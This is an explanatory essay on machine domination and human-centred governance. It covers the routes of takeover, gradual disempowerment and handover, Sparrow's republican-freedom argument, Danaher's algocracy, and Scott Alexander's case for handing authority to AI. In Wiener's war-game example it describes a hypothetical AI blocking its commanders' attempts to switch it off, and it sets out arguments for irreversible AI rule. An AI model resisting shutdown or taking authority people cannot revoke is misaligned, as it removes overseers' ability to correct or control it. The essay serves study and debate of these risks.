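# Should AI Ever Rule People? The Argument Against Machine Domination and Its Use in Human-Centred Governance

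## What the argument says and where it comes from

Machine domination is a condition in which AI systems hold power over people's choices that people can no longer check or take back, whether or not that power harms them. Writers have imagined it since the nineteenth century, with dread or enthusiasm. Many authors today argue that nobody should develop AI in a way that leads to machine domination, even if the machines would rule kindly and competently, and they cite this possibility to argue for limits on AI now. Their opponents range from people who doubt that machines could ever acquire such power to people who would welcome it.

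The definition depends on whether people could still withdraw the power, which distinguishes machine domination from human extinction. People under machine rule are alive and may be thriving. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler expected humans to live with machines as horses and dogs live with humans, and to be better off for it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he would not prefer permanent rule by an AI, but that it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

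AI errors are also separate from domination. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program does not dominate him, because he could have switched it off on any day had he known. A system might also dominate people without making any mistakes.

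Ordinary automation does not amount to domination either. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, recounts how he worked in the 1950s on a system to process cheques for the Bank of America. The number of cheques Americans wrote each year had risen from four billion in 1943 to eight billion in 1952. At such volumes the bank could hardly have gone back to sorting by hand for long, so it came to depend on machinery. But reading numbers off cheques gave the machine no control over whom the bank lent to, and the bank could always buy a different machine. This is delegation, in which a system carries out a task while people keep the authority, and the practical ability, to take it back.

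### Three routes to machine rule

In a takeover, AI systems gain control against the will of the people who built or run them. Part of an example comes from Wiener, who thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Since engineers could not train such a machine on real nuclear wars, they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Suppose, going a step beyond Wiener, that the machine also blocked its commanders' attempts to switch it off, because it could not win once it was off. That would be a takeover, even though nobody had intended to give the machine control over its commanders.

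In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without any seizure of power, through many separate decisions to rely on machines, each sensible enough at the time. Butler described Victorian industry this way, writing that "day by day" more men spent their lives tending or improving machines. As a test, he proposed that people try to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If they found this impossible, he wrote, "the mischief is already done".

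In a handover, people deliberately give AI lasting authority over government or the direction of society. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched something close to this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that America and Russia would build the first two highly intelligent machines, which would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into one. Good called this "a possible route to world government". He wanted the United Nations to control the result, so his scheme would become a full handover only once the United Nations could no longer overrule the machine. Critics now call support for the idea "handoverism", which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a polemic against the head of the AI company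 Anthropic, defines as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species.

The routes to AI rule differ mainly in what people agreed to, and a real case may not fit just one. Teslo's informant expected AI rule because he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Someone who gives up power believing he will lose it anyway has only weakly consented. The evidence also differs by route, since researchers can test whether a system resists shutdown far more easily than whether a society is gradually becoming dependent on AI.

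### The argument in four steps

The case against machine domination runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could come to hold power over people that they cannot take back.
2. Such power would wrong the people under it, even if the AI used it well.
3. So nobody should develop AI with machine rule as the aim, or accept machine rule as a by-product.
4. So certain limits on AI should bind now, before any system holds such power.

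Step 1 is a modest factual claim, since it is only about what could happen. Many of its defenders have superintelligence in mind, though gradual disempowerment might happen with much less capable AI.

Step 2 is the argument's main moral claim. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value, and much of the worry about powerful AI is that this work will fail and the machines will do something terrible. Step 2 would stand even if alignment succeeded well enough to guarantee a kind ruler. Its best-known philosophical support is Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that a person with a kindly master is still unfree. But if people value governing themselves, a machine that ruled them would not be fully aligned.

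The word "accept" in step 3 matters because few companies announce machine rule as a goal. The step also covers a developer who dislikes the prospect but builds towards it anyway. Step 4 needs a further premise about timing. The definition of machine domination partly supplies it, because a limit imposed after machines gain power is useless if people cannot take that power back. The definition does not settle which limits would work or what drawbacks they may have.

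Critics reject different parts of the argument. Sceptics about AI's abilities reject step 1, as do those who think human oversight will keep every grant of power revocable. Writers who see the owners of AI as the greater danger also reject step 1, or at least think it misplaces the threat, because they expect a company or a state to hold the irrevocable power and use the machine as its instrument. Supporters of handover mostly accept step 1 and deny step 2. They hold that sufficiently good rule wrongs nobody, or that what people would gain justifies the wrong. Successionists, who think it acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, deny that human rule has any special claim to protection.

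Teslo's informant saw no alternative to AI rule, though he did not call it good. If he is right, telling developers to avoid it is pointless. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is similarly pessimistic but opposes handover. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI, which is the strictest version of step 4.

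Others accept the first three steps but dispute the fourth. One group would limit what AI may govern but let it do more and more of the world's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew roughly this line in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) covers the surrounding public dispute. Another group raises the distraction objection, which holds that concern about future machine rule draws attention, money or political will away from harms AI already causes. This group can grant that machine rule would be wrong and still want today's rules to address those existing harms instead.

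### From Butler to Weizenbaum

Butler's letter, signed "Cellarius", appeared in June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Drawing on the theory of evolution, Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals or plants had ever changed. People also kept adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, which he thought would serve machines as intellect had served humanity. He predicted that humans would eventually become the inferior race. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. But he allowed that machines might in time reproduce without help, and that it was in people's interest to bring this about, so by his own account their dependence is a weak guarantee of kindness.

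Butler argued that people would probably be happier under "the beneficent rule of the machines", but he ended the letter by demanding war to the death against every one of them. A reader who cares only about welfare should welcome the future he described. Butler gave no reason why contented servitude is bad, so his argument is missing step 2. It is uncertain how far he meant any of this, because the letter includes jokes about courtship between steam engines, and two years later he wrote to the same newspaper describing machines as extensions of the human body. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

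Turing had *Erewhon* in mind in 1951, when he gave a radio talk titled "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He supposed that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists the remark as an early statement that machine intelligence might lead rapidly to takeover. Scholars disagree about its tone, and some think Turing was mostly teasing. In another broadcast that year, he considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain how machines would take control.

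In 1960 Wiener argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, from which many concluded that people would always be able to correct a machine. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. This is good evidence that a designer may fail to predict a machine, but much weaker evidence that a machine could gain power over people, since winning at checkers gives a program no control over the loser.

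The stronger part of Wiener's case concerns speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism, though possible in theory, then comes too late to matter. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, a switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

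Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both intelligent and subservient, as slaveholders did, because complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. He imagined a clever Greek slave who must often have directed the actions of his duller Roman master while appearing to obey. As machines improved, he wrote, Butler's catastrophe came nearer. The slave rules because his master relies on his advice, without ever rebelling or being granted authority, so the example is closest to gradual disempowerment.

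Unlike the others in this history, Good wanted the machines to be built. In his 1962 essay, they make political and economic suggestions, partly to remedy the overpopulation and unemployment they would have caused. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be well worth it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

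Gizmodo overstates the case in calling this passage a simple and elegant proof, because each generation of machines might be harder to design than the last. If the difficulty grew faster than the ability, the explosion would stop. The reasoning does establish that a lead in machine design could produce a larger lead, and if it did, step 1 would be easier to believe. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was obedient enough to explain to people how they could control it. People often leave out this condition when they quote him.

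Weizenbaum changed the question from what machines could do to what people should let them do. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a simple conversation program whose best-known script parodied a psychotherapist, and was startled by how readily people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but insisted that "they ought not be given such tasks". He added that a computer might reach the correct decision in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book traces this view to a distinction between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment.

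The computer scientist John McCarthy attacked the book, which he read as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain. He claimed instead that a computer would always be alien to some human concerns because it would have learned about the world differently from any human. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. The two men disagreed about whether good results settle the matter, as do defenders and opponents of step 2.

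Weizenbaum's grounds are narrower than step 2, however. If a machine judge is objectionable because it lacks human understanding, one that acquired such understanding would not be. He had made a broader objection in 1972, when he wrote that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", there is no basis for challenging it. This objection applies however wise the machine is, because it concerns power that is not accountable to the people it affects.

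### What "human-centred AI" means

Limits on AI are often described as human-centred AI, a phrase with several meanings and more hopeful origins. One forerunner is J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which looked forward to people and computers working together "in intimate association". Licklider was an early advocate of keeping people in the loop, but he assumed the arrangement would be temporary. He thought the partnership would produce the main intellectual advances for a fairly long interim, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would lead in thinking in the distant future.

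Current definitions pull in several directions. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, sets some of them side by side. An academic version speaks of enhancing human capacities instead of replacing them through automation. Researchers at IBM add that the field seeks to preserve human control. The European Union's version makes human values central and ascribes to human beings "a unique and inalienable moral status". Guest finds four themes mixed together in this literature:

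- support for human skills and respect for fundamental rights
- systems that embody human values, such as transparency
- human performance as the benchmark for machines
- psychological methods for studying machines

Some of the themes are in tension. A laboratory that measures its success by how closely a machine matches human performance is working towards a machine that can replace a person, and the first theme is a warning against that.

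*An overview of research on human-centered design* (Yue and Shyu, 2023) uses the phrase even more broadly. It applies "human-centered" to computing that imitates the workings of the brain, in contrast to "machine-centric" deep learning, and also to user-friendly design and policy based on rights. The paper is muddled, but it shows how little the label rules out. A close electronic copy of the human brain, built to surpass human ability, would count as human-centred in the first sense.

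Guest thinks the phrase is nearly redundant, because every AI system already involves human thinking, often the hidden labour of people who prepare its data or correct its output. On this view, it is more useful to ask what a tool does to the person using it. A calculator saves time for an adult who can add, but a child who uses one before learning addition may never learn it. This test works for individual skills but is less useful for judging political authority, since a population could keep all its skills and still have no power to overrule the machines that governed it.

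A benevolent machine government would meet some of these definitions of human-centred AI, since it could serve human interests, enhance human skills and explain its decisions fully. IBM's definition, which requires human control, would exclude it. The European definition might also exclude it, depending on whether dignity requires self-government. The argument against machine domination therefore needs a stricter definition. Its defenders must use "human-centred governance" to mean rules that require AI to preserve human authority as well as respect human interests and dignity.

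## The case that even a kind machine ruler would make people unfree

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, gives a reason to object to contented servitude, which Butler did not do. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made to *Life* magazine in 1970. Minsky said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

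Many researchers worried about this future are working on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that superintelligent machines go on caring about human welfare. Sparrow argues that even if they solved it, people would still be the pets Minsky described, however kind their owner. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will arrive, so his paper assumes step 1 for the sake of argument and defends step 2.

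### From Minsky's pets to a halt on research

Sparrow relies on the republican theory of freedom, an old tradition that Philip Pettit revived in his book *Republicanism* (1997). In this theory, a person is free only if nobody dominates her. One party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

- it has the capacity to interfere with the other party
- it can interfere on an arbitrary basis
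- the interference would affect choices the other party is in a position to make

Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on terms he set. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided it was good for him.

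None of the three conditions mentions what the powerful party wants, so a kind ruler can still meet all of them. A benevolent dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good still decides what their good is. They can do as they like only as long as he lets them, and Sparrow, following Pettit, thinks freedom has to be more resilient than that.

Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to reason and justify themselves in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to check rulers who fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. He sees some merit in the idea that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like an executive serving a legislature, since AI can certainly be a tool for people's own ends. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could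 defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they thought it so urgent to make it friendly. If so, citizens would have no way to check the machine, even if it listened to everyone.

Sparrow adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He thinks many women and many employees already know what this is like. The test is less reliable for machines than for people, though, because it assumes that people judge their relationships accurately, but an AI that is good at reassuring people could put its subjects entirely at ease.

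Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to it. But he allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. He therefore treats freedom as very important but not overriding, and someone who expected enormous benefits from AI could accept his account of domination and still reject the halt.

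Another objection to the halt comes from the Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*. The essay predicts that AI will domesticate people, much as people turned wolves into companions, and considers this far more plausible than extinction. Although this fear resembles Sparrow's, the essay argues against a pause because a pause would hold back commercial AI while armies and intelligence agencies carried on. This challenges Sparrow's remedy but not his account of what is wrong with being a pet.

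### An app, a benefits office and a government

Three invented cases show how the conditions work. Interference here includes force, threats, penalties and deceiving someone about her options (Lovett and Pettit, 2019, *Preserving Republican Freedom*).

| | Navigation app | Welfare algorithm with a right of appeal | Benevolent AI government that nobody can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to interfere | Slight: it can mislead a driver but cannot keep her off a road | Large: it can stop a claimant's income | Very large: it makes and enforces the law |
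| Arbitrary basis | Partly, but she can ignore it or use another app | No, provided an appeal can overturn its decisions | Yes: it serves people's interests, but nothing forces it to |
| Choices affected | Which way to drive | Where to live, which jobs to refuse | Almost any |
| Domination? | Hardly any | None while the appeal works | Yes |

The verdict on the app could easily change. If a delivery firm dismissed drivers for leaving the suggested route, drivers using the same software would face a serious threat from the firm.

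The welfare algorithm can harm a claimant far more than the app can harm a driver, yet it need not dominate the claimant. Republican freedom is compatible with laws and penalties, as long as the people subject to them share control over them. A claimant might lose her appeal and still be free in Pettit's sense. But if the tribunal only confirmed that the software had run as designed, she would have no real way to contest the decision, and the agency using the software would dominate her.

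The AI government might treat people better than any benefits office does, but it would still dominate them because they could do nothing if it stopped. Its designers could give people a constitutional right to remove it. However, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) concludes that a legal power to override a superintelligence is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. He examines a case in which the superintelligence has a limited mandate and needs regular reauthorisation, and humans can legally suspend or dissolve it. Legislators can supervise a central bank because, with help from their own economists, they can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target. They might have no comparable way to judge a superintelligence.

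Rost may ask for too much here. Patients dismiss doctors whose medicine they cannot explain, and a public that disliked its AI government might need only a working off switch and the will to use it. The harder problem, which Wiener raised, is knowing when to use it. Rost says that Pettit developed his theory for people of roughly equal abilities, and that extending it to a permanent gap in ability will probably require new theory. The case against a government that nobody can remove is much clearer than the case against one that people could remove but might never know they should.

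### An AI that cannot want to do harm

Sparrow thinks an AI could dominate people even if its designers built it so that it would never act against them. Suppose a machine comes into existence wanting to serve humanity and never wishes to change. It could still harm people if it wanted to, and for Sparrow that power is enough to make it dominate them, though he admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

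To preserve freedom, he then says, the AI would have to be unable to act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. This concedes that a superintelligence need not dominate people in every conceivable case. It also fits Pettit's theory. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal restraint as protection if it disables the powerful party as a phobia does. For example, a man with a paralysing terror of knives cannot stab anyone. Gentleness alone would not protect others in the same way, because a gentle man could change his mind.

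Sparrow gives three reasons for not relying on this exception. A machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent or as genuinely intelligent. People probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence. And making its motives unchangeable would increase the risk that its idea of human interests came to differ from people's own.

Sparrow presents the last reason as a way for things to go wrong, but it also bears on whether the machine would dominate people. Power is arbitrary if it need not follow people's interests as they judge them. An AI locked into one conception of the human good could never be malicious, but it could overrule everyone who had come to see the good differently. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it incapable of overriding people's refusal. But a machine that must stop when people refuse is doing delegated work, not ruling them,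 so the only superintelligence that clearly escapes the argument is one that leaves people in charge.

### Must the dominator be an agent?

Republican theorists usually hold that only agents can dominate. Lovett and Pettit define domination as a relation between individuals or organised groups, in which one has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily with the other. Laws and customs dominate only in a derived sense, by giving some people power over others, as the law of slavery did for slaveholders. On this account, a superintelligence with no will of its own could not dominate people, though it might ruin them or be the means by which somebody else dominated them. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* argues that the software that manages drivers and couriers is such a means, because it helps a company's owners and managers to dominate its workers. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital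 Domination*, likewise argues that today's advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican liberty.

Pettit's standard for agency is not very high, however. As Simpson describes it, an agent is something that others can talk to and engage with to mutual benefit, which requires it to be reliably rational and consistent in its attitudes. Companies and states meet this standard, and nobody supposes they are conscious. An AI that governed a country and answered questions about its policies would surely meet it too, so Sparrow's argument does not depend on machines having feelings or experiences.

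Machine domination, as defined at the outset, covers more than Pettit's theory does, because it includes systems that have no will but that people can no longer switch off. Such systems would need a separate objection. Simpson suggests in passing that machines might protect people unintentionally. A person kept safe by the police or her neighbours depends on their will, whereas a barrier has no will for her to depend on. But somebody would still have to build and maintain the barrier, and would have power over her through it.

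### Power that nobody uses

Defenders of negative liberty hold that people are free when nobody prevents them from doing what they want. Sparrow blames the popularity of this idea for the neglect of the problem he raises, and suspects that the idea suits the wealthy funders of research on friendly AI. Even if he is right about the funders, the idea could still be true.

Matthew Kramer, one of its defenders, imagines a gentle giant with overwhelming power who lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer agrees that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them any less free. Simpson replies that the giant poses no practical difficulty for republican politics, since there are no such giants and a state might be able to restrain one. But no state could restrain a superintelligence, so in that case the disagreement has practical consequences. Simpson thinks debates of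 this kind risk ending in a standoff over words, with one side saying "she will not interfere, but she could" and the other saying "she could interfere, but she will not".

Some defenders of negative liberty also consider how likely interference is over time. For them, the more reliably kind an AI ruler was, the freer its subjects would be. They would reject step 2 as it stands but could still oppose machine rule, because nobody has any experience from which to estimate how likely such a ruler would be to interfere. They would also object to an AI that governed intrusively, as they would to an intrusive human government.

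The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues instead that having a master is wrong because it gives people inferior status, and he treats freedom as a side issue. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the two ideals and complains that Kolodny misrepresents domination in places. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks that a powerful party can avoid subordinating others by being firmly disposed to hold back. On this view, a superintelligence that left people alone might be acceptable. One that governed them would not be holding back, so people who object to inferior status would have reason to object to it.

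Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, has replied to Sparrow directly. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) considers whether domination by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. In *Super-AI*, Charles Sturt University's summary of the paper, Luck says that if such a machine were bad, the reason would not be a loss of freedom, provided that "the right kind of agent" reduced that freedom. The right kind would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping enough power to interfere for the right reasons. Luck does not claim that such a machine would be good.

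A republican will answer that wanting to maximise freedom is another good intention, and that the AI would be the judge of which reasons were right. But Luck's position suggests a harder challenge, which is that a superintelligent ruler might end most of the domination people already suffer from employers, officials and violent partners, leaving them with one master instead of several. Domination comes in degrees, depending on how many choices the power covers, how much those choices matter and how easily the dominator could interfere. An irremovable AI government would score high on all three measures, but someone whose husband controls her money and movements might still gain from the exchange.

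### Does the argument make everyone unfree?

If the mere capacity to interfere takes away freedom, people may already be unfree without a machine ruler. Carter (2019) raises this objection to a related theory in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, arguing that unfreedom is everywhere if merely possible constraints count. Simpson makes a more elaborate version of the objection against Pettit. In Pettit's system, the state protects individuals from one another, and the people keep the state in check because they are disposed to resist it together. Simpson argues that people who could combine against the state could also combine against any one person, so they dominate each individual. Without that joint power, they could not check the state, and the state would dominate each individual instead.

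Simpson describes a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could do it alone. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree by Pettit's standards, because he can act only with the masters' joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

Simpson also gives an example from rural India, where within living memory mobs lynched Dalits, once called "untouchables", for taking water from wells that upper castes used. Suppose that everyone in a village has now sincerely rejected caste, and a Dalit pumps water there without fear. His only new protection is the villagers' self-restraint, which Pettit does not count as protection. Simpson concludes that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, and that people can be free only if freedom is compatible with relying on one another's self-restraint, which the older republicans called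 civic virtue.

In reply, Lovett and Pettit deny that every group that could combine already has the power to interfere. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could successfully attack her. Even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need a shared plan. In a healthy society, it is risky to ask around for a partner. So the residents have the potential to dominate her but not yet the ability.

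Lovett and Pettit contrast them with the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, who all know that if one of them orders a Black customer out, the rest will back the order. They dominate the Black customer even if nobody says a word. Citizens can be in a similar position towards an abusive government, since protesters expect support. But they can be in that position without also dominating a random individual, because anyone who tried to raise a mob against her would be condemned.

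The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the slave. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily form a plan, but they say that nobody dominates him until the masters have the means to act together. This weakens the link between fear and domination that the eyeball test depends on. And if citizens are safe partly because their neighbours would condemn a mob, their freedom does seem to depend on something close to civic virtue.

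A superintelligent ruler would need no accomplices to interfere with people whenever it chose. It would therefore be a dominator by Lovett and Pettit's stricter standard, which Sparrow can accept without conceding that neighbours dominate one another. Rule by many separate systems might also meet that standard, since copies of one model could probably predict each other far better than strangers in a park can.

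Simpson, however, writes that people with "sufficient internal controls" do not threaten anyone's freedom, and it is hard to see why this would be true only of people. If Simpson is right, an AI with reliable enough self-restraint could rule a free population, contrary to Sparrow's argument. Sparrow could answer that neighbours have long experience of one another and some power to retaliate, while people would have neither with a superintelligence. That is a good reason for distrust, but it relies on evidence and inequality of power, and no longer on capacity alone.

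### Decisions people cannot follow

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming a dominator. He uses "algocracy" to mean governance organised by computer algorithms, and expressly sets aside the idea of machines seizing power. He argues that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens this legitimacy by limiting both. He models his argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, which holds that even if such rulers made better decisions, they would lack legitimate authority over people who could not follow their reasons.

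Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products end up side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route that the software plots. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, and the system achieves it, but nobody could run the warehouse without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions, such as which taxpayers to audit, will come to depend on software in the same way.

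He thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors behind a system's decisions, though not every detail, and that knowing what the system is for is not enough. He sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine-learning programs often cannot show why they produced a result, and each new program is built on many others. Rost separates two problems that are easy to confuse. Sometimes people cannot see a machine's reasoning because they lack the tools, which research may provide. People might also see all of the reasoning and still be unable to follow it, a problem better tools would not solve.

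The requirement of understanding is demanding. Few citizens could explain how their tax code works, and Danaher acknowledges that people already defer to experts. He calls this a compromise that they should overcome if they can. But if existing governments fail the requirement too, it makes more sense to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. His conclusion is compatible with that. He accepts that algorithms might catch more tax evaders and perhaps reduce officials' racial bias, and he wants people to weigh such gains against the loss of participation. His later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy (2020)*, presents algorithmic governance as potentially both liberating and enslaving.

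Unlike Sparrow's argument, Danaher's applies to simple systems without any will, and so to gradual disempowerment. It is weaker against a very articulate AI ruler, which might explain every decision clearly. The objection would then have to be that people had no part in making those decisions.

### Consent and self-determination

In the public debate of autumn 2026, writers appealed to self-determination more directly. In her essay, Teslo describes handover as a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, at what point most of humanity would have consented, and what democracy would then mean.

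Better testing might settle, at least in principle, whether a machine ruler would be benevolent, and a worldwide vote might settle whether people consent to it. But a vote for irreversible rule would bind people not yet born, and the voters themselves would never govern themselves again. Teslo's doubt about democracy would therefore remain even if people made a free and well-informed choice to hand over power. It has less force for someone who, like the blogger Scott Alexander, regards government as a service.

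In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) refuses machine rule with the words "I do not consent". He argues that a ruler could not be kind to humanity as a whole, because humanity has no single will to satisfy. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills. In his view, a ruler who permanently ended the competition would create lasting losers, who would be right to resist. He concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over all these wills.

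This fills a gap in Sparrow's argument. Respecting one person's interests as she judges them is a fairly clear idea, but it is much less clear what that would mean for billions of people who disagree. Democracies create losers too, but a party that loses one election can win the next. Zhou is less convincing when he says that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first. That may be true of people, but applying it to an AI assumes that the machine has interests of its own, which is part of what its designers would be trying to prevent.

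Zhou also worries about a loss that has little to do with power. A friend of his who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimise a run of the game, and had a new world record within a couple of days. Zhou wants a future in which people can perfect themselves instead of having their problems solved for them. An AI that people could switch off at any moment would not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but it might still take over most of the work through which they develop their abilities.

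## The case for handing authority to AI

People already let machines do many jobs, usually because the machines do them better. Supporters of handover think machines could take over the work of government for the same reason. Their best-known statement is Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026. Alexander regards the state as a provider of services, which people may automate like any others. Courts exist to settle disputes and police forces to keep people safe. If machines did this work better, citizens would gain, just as passengers gain from a more punctual railway.

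According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the first part of a newsletter series on handoverism, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, which would have AI rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. In a handover, people still put their own interests first but may find that aligned AIs in positions of control serve those interests best, an outcome Alexander considers plausible.

The service view denies step 2 of the argument against machine domination, the claim that machine rule would wrong people even if the machine used its power well. Sparrow's objection that a kind master is still a master does little to persuade someone who thinks most people never govern anything. In an electorate of a hundred million, one vote almost never decides the result, so a citizen who gave up her vote in exchange for a much better government would lose very little control over her life.

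But voters together can dismiss a government, and this affects how well it serves them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, partly because rulers there must face elections and a free press. Supporters of handing authority to AI can answer that elections give rulers who might not care a reason to serve people well, and that an AI that really cared would not need this incentive. The service view therefore depends heavily on how sure people can be that the AI does care.

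### Five forms of AI rule

Alexander describes five forms of AI rule, which Parekh places on a scale that starts from human control today. Going by their names, they would work roughly as follows:

- Kemalist AI: Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before returning power to civilians. An AI on this model would leave government to people and step in only if they broke the basic rules.
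- President Claude: an AI, here Anthropic's model, would hold executive office, presumably alongside a legislature and courts.
- Parliament of Angels: many well-meaning AIs would deliberate and decide together, so that no single system's mistakes prevailed.
- Night Watchman: political theorists use this phrase for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI night watchman would prevent the worst harms and otherwise leave people alone.
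- God: one supremely capable AI would decide for itself how to arrange the world.

For the last form, Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. In a passage Teslo quotes, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this form to the other four. The preference makes sense if one grants his assumption, because rules written in advance would only hold back an AI that understood the human good better than people do.

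An AI that does less does not necessarily have less power, so the scale can mislead. A president whom voters can replace after a fixed term is doing delegated work, however many decisions she makes. A guardian that hardly ever acts still has the final say over everything if it can overrule any government and nobody can remove it. Kemalist AI could therefore dominate people more thoroughly than President Claude would, even though it looks like the mildest of the five.

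### The argument from safety records

Driverless cars offer a model for deciding when to trust a machine. Hardly anyone who rides in one understands its software, but regulators can compare the car's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. If the car's record is clearly better, requiring a human driver will lead to more deaths. Supporters of handing authority to AI can apply the same reasoning to other decisions. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI system make many decisions about its patients because the evidence shows that it is more competent than the doctors and nurses. The hospital would be trusting the system not to kill the patients, which it could easily do.

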